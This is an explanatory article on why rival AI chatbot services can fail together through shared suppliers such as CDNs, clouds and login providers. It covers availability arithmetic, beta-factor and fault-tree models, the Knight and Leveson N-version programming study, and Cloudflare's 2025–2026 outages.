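# Common-mode failures from shared infrastructure across AI services

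## How AI services depend on other companies' infrastructure

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, chatbots from three competing companies, had overlapping outages. Outages of one chatbot are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to fail at once. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), public information did not confirm a common cause.

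Rival AI services can fail together because they rent much of their equipment and software from the same suppliers. A *common-mode failure* occurs when one shared cause makes several supposedly separate systems fail. For example, a fault at one network company could cut off two competing chatbots at the same time. ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company, points out that a company using other firms' networks and data centres can probably grow faster than one that builds everything itself. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, ran all its models on Microsoft's cloud from 2019 to 2023. Built In's *OpenAI Is Building Its Own Global AI Infrastructure* reports that it has since also struck major deals with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Oracle, CoreWeave and Google.

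OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, each publish a list of sub-processors, the outside companies that handle customers' data for them. Both lists include Cloudflare, Microsoft, Google, AWS, the login company WorkOS and the customer-support company Intercom. OpenAI's list (OpenAI, 2026) covers its business products and its API, through which other companies' software sends requests. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes in companies' terms, captured Anthropic's list on 21 July. It also archived a clause from the privacy policy of xAI, which makes Grok, that refers to outside providers by category (hosting, cloud, content delivery and safety monitoring).

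A fault at a supplier on both lists would not necessarily stop both customers. Two companies can rent from AWS in different cities, and neither list shows the share of traffic each supplier carries. The risk depends on the supplier's role in the service.

### The path of one request

Ookla, the company behind the outage-reporting site Downdetector, divides an AI service into four layers, as described in IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*. A question typed into a phone passes through all four. The product layer is what the user sees. The orchestration layer handles login, model selection, usage limits and scheduling. The hyperscaler layer, named after the largest cloud companies, contains the computers, databases and storage. The edge and access layer is the route into the service from the internet.

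The phone starts with only a name, such as chatgpt.com, and uses the *Domain Name System* (DNS) to look up the service's network address. The user's internet provider often runs the server that handles this lookup, though Cloudflare and Google offer public alternatives, and the AI company may pay another firm to publish its address. If the lookup fails, the phone cannot find the service even when all of the service's machines are working. Programs inside a cloud also use DNS to find each other, so lookups can fail there too. On 20 October 2025, a DNS fault in an AWS database service led to more than 315,000 problem reports in the United States, according to Ookla.

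The address usually leads to a *content delivery network* (CDN), a group of servers that sit between users and a website. They forward traffic, store copies of content and filter attacks and bots. Cloudflare is the CDN on both OpenAI's and Anthropic's lists, and it handles each request at a data centre near the user. Anthropic also lists Arkose Labs and Sift, which specialise in detecting fraud and abuse. An incident at a CDN can affect otherwise unrelated services. On 18 November 2025, a Cloudflare incident degraded Downdetector, a site people use to check for outages, according to IsDown's *Downdetector.com, API and Explorer* (2025). Dependence can also be mutual. Cloudflare (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as suppliers for its AI Gateway, and Google, Oracle and CoreWeave as suppliers for some of its products.

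AI services also rely on other companies for login. OpenAI uses Okta's Auth0 service to authenticate users, and its business customers can choose WorkOS to connect their staff accounts. Anthropic uses WorkOS for single sign-on. Many people log in with Apple or Google accounts. In November 2026 Anthropic (2026) reported a fault in Sign in with Apple on its iPhone app that lasted 66 hours and mainly affected new accounts. The company told new users to sign up with Google or email instead.

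The request now reaches software that the AI company largely writes itself but often runs on rented machines. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, the Microsoft engineers Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) describe a typical arrangement. A gateway receives the request, a load balancer picks a group of machines with spare capacity, and an engine on those machines runs the model. These parts form the *data plane*, the systems that carry out users' requests. The *control plane* configures, schedules and authorises the service. For example, it gives the load balancer its list of servers.

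Control-plane mistakes spread quickly because many machines follow the same instructions. On 25 July 2026, an incompatible configuration update at OpenAI stopped an internal service from retrieving user data, and requests failed across ChatGPT, the API and the coding tool Codex. Engineers withdrew the update within an hour. According to OpenAI (2026), a bug then allowed an automatic deployment to reinstate it, and the products failed again. A smaller configuration mismatch can also cause errors by misdirecting traffic. Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026) traced about two hours of errors to inconsistent server settings, which caused the load balancer to overload some servers.

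The same stage checks whether a user has sent too many requests, and its designers must decide what happens when that check breaks. The system can *fail open*, letting requests through, or *fail closed*, blocking them. On 2 June 2026, the limiter for Codex failed closed when a system behind it malfunctioned, and Codex refused valid requests as if users had exceeded their limits (OpenAI, 2026). If the limiter had failed open, Codex would have accepted requests from everyone, including users who were over the limit.

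To continue a conversation, an AI service needs the user's account and history, which are stored in cloud databases. *Scaling PostgreSQL to power 800 million ChatGPT users* (Zhang, 2026) describes a central database at OpenAI. A single primary server on Microsoft's Azure cloud handles every change to the database, and nearly 50 copies around the world handle requests that only read from it. OpenAI also keeps a continuously updated standby, which engineers can promote if the primary fails. This is a form of *failover*, which means switching to a backup system or provider when the first one fails. Because the standby is also on Azure, it protects against the loss of a server but not the loss of Azure itself.

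Cloud providers house databases and computers in *cloud regions*, each a group of data centres in one area that the provider runs as a unit. Customers often spread their work over several regions, but not evenly. Anthropic, for example, may process requests in the United States, Europe, Asia or Australia, but it stores data in the United States. On 23 July 2026, a supplier that OpenAI did not name extended routine network maintenance to the wrong devices, which disrupted traffic into and out of one region. OpenAI's engineers redirected traffic elsewhere. After an initial recovery, the supplier's automatic defences against floods of hostile traffic activated in additional regions and dropped requests there. The disruption lasted almost seven hours in total, according to OpenAI (2026).

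After these steps, the model computes a reply to the question from the phone. Running a trained AI model to answer requests is called *inference*, and it happens on a cluster of graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026) describes two phases. The cluster first processes the whole prompt in parallel, then produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, reading all the model's parameters again for each token. It also keeps intermediate results in the chips' memory, so another machine cannot simply continue a half-finished answer.

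OpenAI rents computing from Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, AWS and Cerebras, and Anthropic rents it from Google, AWS and Microsoft. InfoQ (2025) reported that Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chips (Nvidia's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs), each of which needs its own adjustments. Using several families gives some protection against a fault in one, but it also adds software that can go wrong.

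A *failure domain* is the set of machines or services that one fault can take down together. It can be a rack of servers on one power supply or a whole site. Runtime's *Anthropic is still struggling with Claude reliability*, for example, mentions drone strikes on AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Engineers try to keep these domains small. Ranganathan and colleagues examined 156 serious incidents on Microsoft's platform between April and June 2025 and found that about 96% affected a single endpoint, the address at which a model receives requests. Roughly 60% began in the inference engine and only 20% in infrastructure, such as faulty machines or missing capacity. These figures suggest that most serious incidents are local, but they come from one provider, so they cannot measure how often a fault spreads from one company to another.

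The answer returns through the gateway and the CDN, and a fault in either can cut it off halfway. Some answers also depend on another supplier. For just over 24 hours on 12 and 13 November 2026, an incident at Microsoft caused Claude's connection to Microsoft 365 to return errors for many requests to users' mail and calendars. Other parts of Claude did not depend on this connection.

AI services also depend on the supply of chips. In February 2025 OpenAI staggered the launch of its GPT-4.5 model because, according to its chief executive Sam Altman, it had "run out of GPUs". Such a shortage limits how many users a company can serve over the following months. It does not stop a running service within minutes, as a DNS or login fault can, because the chips already installed keep working.

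### Common-mode failures, cascades and coincidences

An error message on the phone gives almost no information about which of these steps failed. When two chatbots fail together, it also doesn't show which of three possible causes is responsible.

In a common-mode failure, one cause directly affects several systems. OpenAI's faulty update of 25 July caused one within a single company, because ChatGPT, the API and Codex all relied on the service it broke. A Cloudflare fault that blocked both ChatGPT and Claude would be a common-mode failure across companies.

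A *cascade* is a sequence in which one system's failure causes the next to fail. Zhang describes a pattern behind several serious incidents at OpenAI. A cache, which holds copies of frequently used data, fails, and the requests it used to handle go to the database. The database slows down, requests time out, and software retries them. The retries add to the load, which can degrade all of ChatGPT and the API.

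AI services can fail at the same time by coincidence. For example, a load balancer at Anthropic and a configuration file at OpenAI could go wrong in the same hour for unrelated reasons. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* observes that, for a business whose backup plan is to switch from one chatbot to another, the practical result is much the same as if the failures were linked.

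Investigators cannot distinguish a common-mode failure from a cascade by timing alone. To establish a common-mode failure, they have to trace both outages to something that both services used. For a cascade, they have to show that the first failure passed load or errors to the second service. One incident can also involve both, as on 2 June, when an internal OpenAI service kept opening connections until it used up shared capacity, which disrupted login, Codex and the API together.

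Most people treat common-cause and common-mode failures as the same thing, but strict engineering usage distinguishes them. A *common-cause failure* is any set of failures with a shared cause. A *common-mode failure* is one in which the components also fail in the same way. If a cooling fault shuts down one server and makes another return corrupted answers, the failures have a common cause but different modes. Below, "common-mode failure" refers to both cases.

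Engineers use a measure called the *beta factor*, which is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with its backups. If 5 of a server's 100 failures have such a cause, its beta factor is 0.05.

### What availability figures mean

Availability is the share of time a service works. A year has 8,760 hours, so expected yearly downtime is 8,760 hours multiplied by one minus the availability. Companies often report on 90-day periods instead, which have 2,160 hours.

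| Availability | Downtime in a year | Downtime in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 87.6 hours (about 3.7 days) | 21.6 hours |
| 99.9% | 8.8 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 99.99% | 53 minutes | 13 minutes |

Each additional nine of availability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, cuts downtime by a factor of ten. Runtime's *As AI adoption surges, AI uptime remains a big problem* found that the three largest cloud providers averaged about 99.97% in 2024, or some two and a half hours of downtime, while OpenAI and Anthropic struggled in late 2025 to stay above 99%. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) put Anthropic's API at about 99.05% over the 90 days to late April 2026, or roughly 20 hours of disruption. By late August, Anthropic (2026) reported 99.46%, or just under 12 hours.

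Uptime figures depend heavily on what a company counts. In late November 2026, OpenAI's status page listed 99.26% uptime for ChatGPT as a whole, lower than for any of its parts. Ordinary conversations had 99.95% uptime, and the least reliable part, the agent that carries out tasks for users, had 99.55%. The overall figure probably counts a fault in any part as a fault in ChatGPT. If so, the service was far more reliable for someone who only wanted to chat than that figure implies.

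The long path of a request also lowers availability. Suppose a service needs six steps, each of which works 99.9% of the time, and the steps fail independently. The chance that all six work at once is 0.999 to the sixth power, or about 99.4%, which means about 52 hours of downtime a year, compared with 8.8 for a single step. If the steps shared a supplier and tended to fail at the same time, total downtime would be lower because the outages would overlap. Overlapping outages are harmful for a service and its backup, however, because the backup is useless when both are down.

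## Why backups fail together

A business that pays for two AI providers can estimate how often both will be down at once by multiplying the share of time each is down, but only if the two fail independently. If each is down 1% of the time, both would be down 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year, compared with almost 88 hours for one provider alone. The providers' shared suppliers are a good reason to doubt that their failures are independent.

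### Conditional failure probability

Failures are independent when an outage at provider A makes an outage at provider B neither more nor less likely. A more general formula works whether or not this is true:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

P(A) is the share of time that A is down, and P(B given A) is the share of A's downtime when B is also down. Multiplying P(A) by P(B) means assuming that P(B given A) equals P(B).

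In the example, A is down for 87.6 hours a year. If B is down for 1% of those hours, the business has no provider for 53 minutes. If B is down for 10% of them, it has none for 8.8 hours, and at 50%, for 44 hours. B's annual availability could be 99% in all three cases, so the business cannot tell from B's published uptime which case applies. That figure mostly covers hours when A was working and nobody needed B as a backup.

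### The beta factor

Nuclear engineers met this problem early, because reactors rely on duplicate pumps, valves and shutdown channels that must not all fail at once. Apostolakis (1975) found in *The Effect of a Certain Class of Potential Common Mode Failures* that a common-mode failure of a reactor's protection channels was orders of magnitude more likely than a joint failure by chance. Fleming (1974) introduced the beta factor model in *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems*. *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, a 1989 guide that Fleming co-wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes the beta factor as the first model of common-cause events that analysts used in practical risk studies.

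The model uses the beta factor, β, to divide a component's probability of failure, Q, into a shared part, βQ, and a separate part, (1 − β)Q. It assumes that a shared cause takes down every component in the group. For two providers with the same Q, this gives approximately:

P(both down) = βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

The squared term covers separate faults that happen to overlap. With Q at 1% and β at 10%, the shared part is 0.1%, or 8.8 hours a year. Each provider's separate part is 0.9%, which squared is 0.0081%, or 43 minutes a year. Both providers are therefore down at the same time for about 9.5 hours a year, more than ten times the figure from simple multiplication.

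Adding a third provider exposed to the same shared cause helps very little. It cuts the chance overlap from 43 minutes to 23 seconds a year, but the shared cause still takes down all three providers for 8.8 hours. If the three failed independently, they would be down together for about 32 seconds a year.

The shared part therefore sets a minimum for how often all the providers are down at once. A fourth or tenth provider would make chance overlaps rarer, but it would go down with the others whenever the shared cause occurred. The table shows the effect of different values of β when each provider is down 1% of the time.

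| Beta factor | Two providers both down, per year | Three providers all down, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (independent) | 53 minutes | 32 seconds |
| 1% | 1.7 hours | 53 minutes |
| 5% | 5.2 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 10% | 9.5 hours | 8.8 hours |
| 20% | 18.1 hours | 17.5 hours |

Even a beta factor of 1% roughly doubles the joint downtime of two providers. Shared faults also affect which repairs are worth making. At a beta factor of 10%, halving the shared faults would cut the business's downtime by more than four hours a year, compared with about half an hour from halving the faults that each provider has on its own.

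These figures depend on the assumption that a shared cause always takes down the whole group, but a bad software update might reach two providers and miss the third. According to the NRC guide, real common-cause events often spare some components, and the model is only slightly pessimistic for groups of up to three or four but too pessimistic for larger ones. Engineers can add parameters for causes that hit only part of a group, as the *multiple Greek letter* model does. If a cause that takes down two particular providers reaches the third only half the time, all three are down together for about 4.5 hours a year instead of 8.8. Adding the third provider then helps considerably more, but shared causes still set a lower limit on downtime.

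A shared cause also needs a way to reach several components, which the guide calls a *coupling mechanism*. The mechanism can be functional, as when two pumps draw on one power supply; spatial, as when a fire spreads through a room; or human, as when a maintenance crew repeats the same mistake on every pump. The equivalents for AI services are a common CDN, a common data centre, and an engineer who applies the same faulty setting everywhere.

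Backups are also less likely to fail together when faults reach them at different times. The guide describes a plant that services three pumps one month apart and tests each one a month after its service. An error made on the first pump will probably be found before anyone repeats it on the third. Wyman and Johnson observe in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design* that common-mode hardware failures often occur at different times, which has helped existing systems cope with them. But identical software in identical systems can fail everywhere at once.

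### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

The beta factor measures the shared part without identifying what is shared. To find that, engineers use a *fault tree*, which starts from the failure they want to prevent, called the top event, and works back to the basic events that could cause it. An AND gate means all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means any one is enough. The standard text is the *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), which grew out of a course for NRC staff and contractors. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) calls it the leading technical source on the method.

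Consider a business that can use either of two AI providers. They run on different clouds but share one CDN. Its fault tree looks like this:

- **Top event: the business cannot reach either provider (AND)**
  - Provider A is unavailable (OR)
    - A's own systems fail
    - Cloud 1 fails
    - The CDN fails
  - Provider B is unavailable (OR)
    - B's own systems fail
    - Cloud 2 fails
    - The CDN fails

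PTC's *Fussell-Vesely Importance* defines a *cut set* as a set of basic events whose occurrence causes the top event. A cut set is *minimal* if removing any one event would stop it from being a cut set. Combining each of A's three possible faults with each of B's gives nine combinations, but several are not minimal. For example, a failure of A's systems together with a CDN failure includes an unnecessary event, because the CDN failure alone is enough to cut off both providers. Removing the unnecessary events leaves five minimal cut sets.

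To see which of them matter, suppose each provider's own systems fail 0.7% of the time, each cloud 0.2% and the CDN 0.1%. Each provider is then down about 1% of the time, as before.

| Minimal cut set | Probability | Expected time per year |
|---|---|---|
| CDN | 0.1% | 8.8 hours |
| A's systems and B's systems | 0.0049% | 26 minutes |
| A's systems and cloud 2 | 0.0014% | 7 minutes |
| Cloud 1 and B's systems | 0.0014% | 7 minutes |
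| Cloud 1 and cloud 2 | 0.0004% | 2 minutes |

The total is about 9.5 hours, as in the beta factor example, because the CDN causes a tenth of each provider's downtime. The CDN is the most reliable part of the tree, but it accounts for more than 90% of the time when the business has no provider.

Suppose provider B moves to cloud 1. A failure of that cloud is now enough to take down both providers, which makes it a minimal cut set by itself, and joint downtime rises from 9.5 hours to almost 27. Each provider is still available 99% of the time, so a customer who watched only the providers' uptime figures would not notice the change.

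Fault trees and beta factors work best together. The NRC guide reserves common-cause models for shared causes that the tree does not already include as events. An analyst who adds the CDN to the tree as its own event must therefore remove CDN outages from the beta factor to avoid counting them twice. The remaining beta would cover less visible links, such as a bug in software that both clouds run. To find such links, the guide recommends looking for equipment that is similar, shares operating procedures, or is in the same place.

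A tree can include only the dependencies the analyst knows about. Tools that audit systems for independence can reveal some of the others. A simple tree like this one also has no branch for a cascade in which A fails and its users overload B. To include that, the analyst must raise the probability of B's failure whenever A is down, which requires the conditional probability introduced earlier.

### Why separate design does not guarantee independence

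The tree above treats faults in A's and B's systems as unrelated, which seems reasonable if different engineers wrote them. In the 1970s and 1980s, *N-version programming* relied on the same assumption. Several teams write separate programs from one specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. If the teams make different mistakes, the correct programs will outvote the faulty one. Airbus used a two-program version in the A310's flap and slat control, which disconnected if the programs' outputs differed by too much.

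*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of the idea. Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The organisers told the students not to discuss the work with each other and answered their questions by email to avoid giving accidental hints. Before entering the experiment, each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from all of them.

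Twenty-seven student programs passed, nine from the University of Virginia and eighteen from the University of California, Irvine. The researchers then ran each one on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program. Six never failed, and 23 were correct in more than 99.9% of cases.

The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did not fail independently. At least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together twice. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

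A low overall failure rate can make a program look like a better backup than it is. In the experiment, a program from Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from Irvine failed on every one of those cases, even though the Irvine program's overall failure rate was less than 0.1%.

The students made related mistakes because they found the same parts of the problem difficult, not because they copied from each other. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically valid but gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student forgot one of the two arrangements in which three points lie on a straight line. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs.

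Professionals might have done better than students, although the program by the experiment's most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. The programs were also short, between 327 and 1,004 lines, and all solved the same problem. Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other applications.

Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and the researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They stressed that they had tested only whether failures were statistically independent, and that the original paper had not concluded that several versions are useless. A group of programs can still be more reliable than one, but by less than multiplying their individual failure probabilities would predict.

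Two mathematical models explain how separately written programs can fail together. The earlier one is by Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. It treats each program as a random draw from all the programs that developers might have written. Some inputs are harder than others, so let θ be the chance that a randomly drawn program fails on a given input. The probability that one program fails is the average of θ over all inputs. For two programs, the result is:

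P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance measures how much the difficulty differs between inputs. It is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, it makes joint failures more common than they would be if the programs failed independently. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each program has a 10% chance of failing on them, and neither ever fails on the rest. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one input in a million. Instead, both fail on 1% of the hard inputs, or one input in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often.

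The two programs in this example are unconnected, so a failure of one on a hard input doesn't affect the other. Their failures are correlated only because the same inputs are hard for both.

The model can also describe online services if busy and quiet periods replace hard and easy inputs. Suppose two providers share no suppliers, but each is down 8.2% of the time during the busiest tenth of the year and 0.2% of the time otherwise, which averages 1%. Even if their faults are unrelated within each period, both are down at the same time for about 5.9 hours a year, instead of the 53 minutes expected if each had a constant 1% chance of being down.

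Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, extended the model to programs that developers write by different methods. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, θ₁ and θ₂, and the variance gives way to a covariance:

P(both fail) = (average of θ₁) × (average of θ₂) + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the programs then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. In the earlier example, the two programs would never fail together if the hard 1% of inputs for one method didn't overlap with the hard 1% for the other.

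This result makes deliberate variety more promising than separation alone. Two teams that never speak to each other but use the same textbooks, tools and algorithms may still struggle with the same inputs. Teams that use different algorithms have a better chance of failing on different ones, though the model does not guarantee it.

N-version programming is of practical interest again because language models have made programs cheap to write. N versions used to cost about N times as much as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with generating many programs from the same specification. If one language model writes all of them, they may share the same mistakes, much as the students' programs did.

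### Limits of the estimates

The 10% beta factor in the examples is an assumption. To measure it, an analyst needs a record of joint failures, and joint failures are rare. If shared faults cause an average of two joint outages a year, at random times, there is still about a 14% chance that a year will pass without one. A customer who concluded from such a year that the providers fail independently would be wrong.

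The nuclear industry has kept records of common-cause failures for decades and still has few recent events to analyze. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the NRC's database gained 164 common-cause events between 1997 and 2001 but only 13 between 2017 and 2020. Only two of those 13 disabled every component in the group. The decline is good for the plants, but analysts may need new methods to produce meaningful estimates from so few events.

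Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when the required reliability is extremely high, experiments cannot justify assuming that program versions fail independently, because failures are too rare for any feasible test to show enough of them. AI services are far less reliable and fail often enough to provide some data, but a few years of joint outages can give only a rough estimate of beta, especially as providers keep changing suppliers.

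Borrowing a number from another setting is also risky. The *alpha factor*, a measure closely related to beta, is the share of failure events that take down a given number of components at once. Ma and colleagues found that starting estimates of it for strainers, which filter debris out of water, were two to three times higher than a general estimate for all components, while those for pumps were about 40% to 70% lower. These newer estimates contradict the 1989 NRC guide's observation that beta did not seem to vary much between very different kinds of components. Ma and colleagues also caution against using figures from within one reactor unit for equipment in different units, where the links are probably weaker. For the same reason, a beta factor from servers inside one AI company would probably be too high for two rival companies.

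The estimated risk of common-cause failure also depends on which components analysts group together. NRC staff have warned that uncertainty about these groups can lead analysts to overestimate that risk. Two AI companies that rent from AWS might belong in one group if they use the same region and in separate groups if they do not.

A single overall figure can hide large differences between causes. For one group of motor-driven pumps, Ma and colleagues estimated an overall chance of about 1.1% that a failure involves exactly two pumps. For failures with an environmental cause, such as heat or debris, the chance was about 3.5%. Plant engineers who knew only the overall figure would not know to check the environment first.

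A customer with two AI providers cannot tell from the beta factor alone which shared component makes both fail. A beta factor of 10% could come entirely from a shared CDN or entirely from a shared login service. The expected joint downtime would be the same in both cases, but moving one provider to a different CDN would remove the shared outages only if the CDN caused them.

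## Failures of content delivery networks

Cloudflare, the CDN that both OpenAI and Anthropic list as a supplier, publishes a technical account of each of its major outages. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026), written by a reliability engineer, describes these accounts as the most detailed in the industry. Outsiders can use them to trace a shared failure from its cause to the error page.

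### Why AI companies use a CDN

In MPR News' *Cloudflare resolves outage that impacted thousands, ChatGPT, X and more* (2025), information technology professor Mike Chapple says that putting a CDN in front of a site's own servers (the *origin*) protects the site from floods of traffic and speeds up its responses.

Protection probably matters more to an AI company. In a *distributed denial-of-service* (DDoS) attack, thousands of hijacked machines send so many requests that real users cannot get through. Bots can also send prompts in bulk, and each prompt that reaches a model uses time on expensive chips. A CDN can reject much of this traffic before it reaches the origin.

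A CDN speeds up a chatbot less than an ordinary website. It can store a newspaper's front page close to its readers, but a chatbot writes a new answer to each question. *Smaller, Smarter, Closer* (2025) reports network delays of tens to hundreds of milliseconds for cloud-based language models, depending on the provider and the user's location. CDNs can shorten these delays by managing the route, but the model still runs in a distant data centre.

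An AI company whose CDN fails can restore service by sending users straight to its origin servers, but it then loses the CDN's protection against attacks.

*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, by the company's chief executive (Prince, 2025), describes how a request passes through Cloudflare's network. After decryption, the request enters a program called the core proxy, which applies each customer's firewall rules, bot checks and routing. The proxy runs on servers worldwide, which need up-to-date instructions because attackers change tactics quickly. Cloudflare sent new bot-detection data to its whole network every few minutes, and a separate global configuration system could reach every server within seconds. The company released new software gradually, with health checks along the way. In late 2025 the two faster channels lacked the same safeguards, so a mistake in either could quickly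 spread across the network.

### The outage of 18 November 2025

The November outage began when Cloudflare's engineers tried to make their ClickHouse database system safer. ClickHouse spreads data over many machines. Users query combined tables in a database called "default", which draw on underlying tables in another called "r0". The engineers wanted these queries to run under each user's own account instead of a shared one, so that one bad query could not harm other users. At 11:05 UTC they changed the permissions to let users also see details of the r0 tables.

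An existing query had relied on the old permissions. Every five minutes, it looked up a table's columns to build a file for Cloudflare's bot-detection model, which scores how likely each request is to be automated. The file listed the model's *features*, the traits it uses to make this prediction. The query specified the table but not its database, so it now also returned columns from the r0 database, which added duplicates to the file.

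The proxy could load at most 200 features because it reserved memory for them in advance, and it normally used about 60. Prince writes that the change more than doubled the number of rows. The number must have more than tripled to exceed the limit.

Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of the proxy, FL, to a new one, FL2. When FL2 loaded the oversized file, it did not handle the resulting error and crashed, so visitors saw an error page. FL kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots therefore blocked many real people, while those who did not use them saw no effect. Having two versions gave limited protection because both read the same file, so they failed from a common cause, though in different modes.

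| Time (UTC) | Event on 18 November 2025 |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | Customers' traffic shows its first errors |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers move two internal services off the new proxy, which reduces the impact |
| 13:37 | Engineers are confident that the bot file is the trigger and work on restoring an older one |
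| 14:24 | Engineers stop the production of new bot files |
| 14:30 | A good file reaches the whole network, and most services recover |
| 17:06 | All services work normally |

Engineers took about two hours to identify the file, partly because the symptoms resembled a DDoS attack. The network repeatedly recovered and failed again because Cloudflare was introducing the permission change to one part of the database at a time, and each run of the query produced a good or a bad file depending on which part it used. Cloudflare's status page, which ran entirely on other companies' infrastructure, happened to go down too, and some engineers mistook the coincidence for evidence that an attack had caused both failures.

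Early public statements showed the same confusion. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that a spokesperson described a spike in unusual traffic, while Cloudflare told Axios (2025) that it had no evidence of an attack. Outside measurements by ThousandEyes showed that Cloudflare's servers were reachable but returned errors, which suggested that an internal fault was preventing them from processing requests.

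The failure also affected Cloudflare's dashboard, where customers change their settings. The dashboard used Turnstile, a Cloudflare product, to check that people logging in were human. When Turnstile failed, most customers who were not already logged in could not log in, so they could not use the dashboard to route traffic around Cloudflare. After the main repair, a backlog of login attempts overloaded the dashboard for another 50 minutes.

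According to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025), the outage affected ChatGPT, OpenAI's video app Sora and, reportedly, Claude. ChatGPT was back by 10 a.m. in New York (15:00 UTC), which fits Cloudflare's repair at 14:30. SiliconANGLE put the whole outage at about five and a half hours, including the slow recovery of the last services.

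The Cloudflare outage is strong evidence of a common-mode failure across rival AI companies. Cloudflare published the cause, OpenAI and Anthropic both list it as a supplier, and their services had trouble during the outage. The evidence is stronger for ChatGPT than for Claude, because the account by Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, does not name customers and SiliconANGLE describes Claude's problems only as reported. The fault was in the layer between the models and their users, so the models were probably still running.

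### The outage of 5 December 2025

Seventeen days later, Cloudflare failed again, this time for 25 minutes. Customers accounting for about 28% of its web traffic lost service. Cloudflare traced the outage to its response to a serious vulnerability in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Cloudflare's firewall held up to 128 kilobytes of each request in memory for inspection, and engineers were raising that limit to 1 megabyte to catch attacks on React.

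They introduced this change gradually, as intended. But an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so they turned the tool off using the global configuration system, which reached every server within seconds.

To disable the tool, the engineers used a *killswitch*, a control for quickly turning off a faulty rule. Nobody had used it before on this type of rule, which runs a second set of rules. The old proxy correctly skipped the rule but then tried to read results that the rule had never produced. The bug had gone unnoticed for years. It affected customers who were on the old proxy and used a standard set of Cloudflare's firewall rules. The new proxy, written in a different programming language, did not have the bug.

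The error reached the whole network by 08:48 UTC, one minute after the change. Engineers declared an incident at 08:50 and had reversed the change everywhere by 09:12. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) still favours killswitches, because complex systems eventually behave unexpectedly and engineers then need controls they can use immediately.

In both the November and December outages, a change made for safety or security exposed an old flaw and reached the entire network before anyone could see its effects. The new proxy crashed in November but kept working in December. Running different code in the old and new proxies protected customers against a bug in one of them, but gave much less protection against bad data sent to both.

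Engineers fixed the December outage faster because they knew which change they had just made. In November, the first errors appeared more than 20 minutes after the change, and the network's brief recoveries misled them. Before the December outage, Cloudflare had planned but not finished safeguards that it believed would have helped prevent it. The company has since reported finishing them. It wrote that both incidents caused errors for nearly all its customers, which is hard to reconcile with its own figure of 28% of traffic for December.

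Fastly, a CDN company that competes with Cloudflare, had a similar failure in 2021. According to ITPro's *Fastly blames software bug for major outage*, one customer made a valid configuration change that triggered a hidden bug, causing 85% of Fastly's network to return errors and disrupting service for many other customers. Fastly noticed within a minute and had 95% of its network working normally within 49 minutes.

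### CDN incidents in 2026

On 20 February 2026, a program that Cloudflare had written to help prevent such outages caused one. Some customers bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare, which announces to other networks that it can deliver traffic for those addresses. Engineers had been removing addresses from this service manually, which they considered risky, so they automated the task. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that the new program was meant to request only the addresses awaiting deletion, but it sent the filter for them with an empty value. The server ignored the empty filter and returned every address range in the service, and the program began deleting them all.

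Engineers stopped it after 50 minutes. By then it had withdrawn about 1,100 of the 4,306 ranges, and many services using them were unreachable. Many customers could restore their own addresses from the dashboard, but about 300 ranges had also lost their settings and needed manual repair. The last came back at 23:03 UTC, about five hours after the first withdrawals. (Tuber and Trumic give a total of just over six hours, which does not match their timeline.)

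The program worked through the addresses one after another, so three quarters of the ranges were still in service when engineers intervened. The December change, by contrast, reached every server within a minute. The tests had missed the February bug because they covered the steps a customer would take, but not changes a program made by itself.

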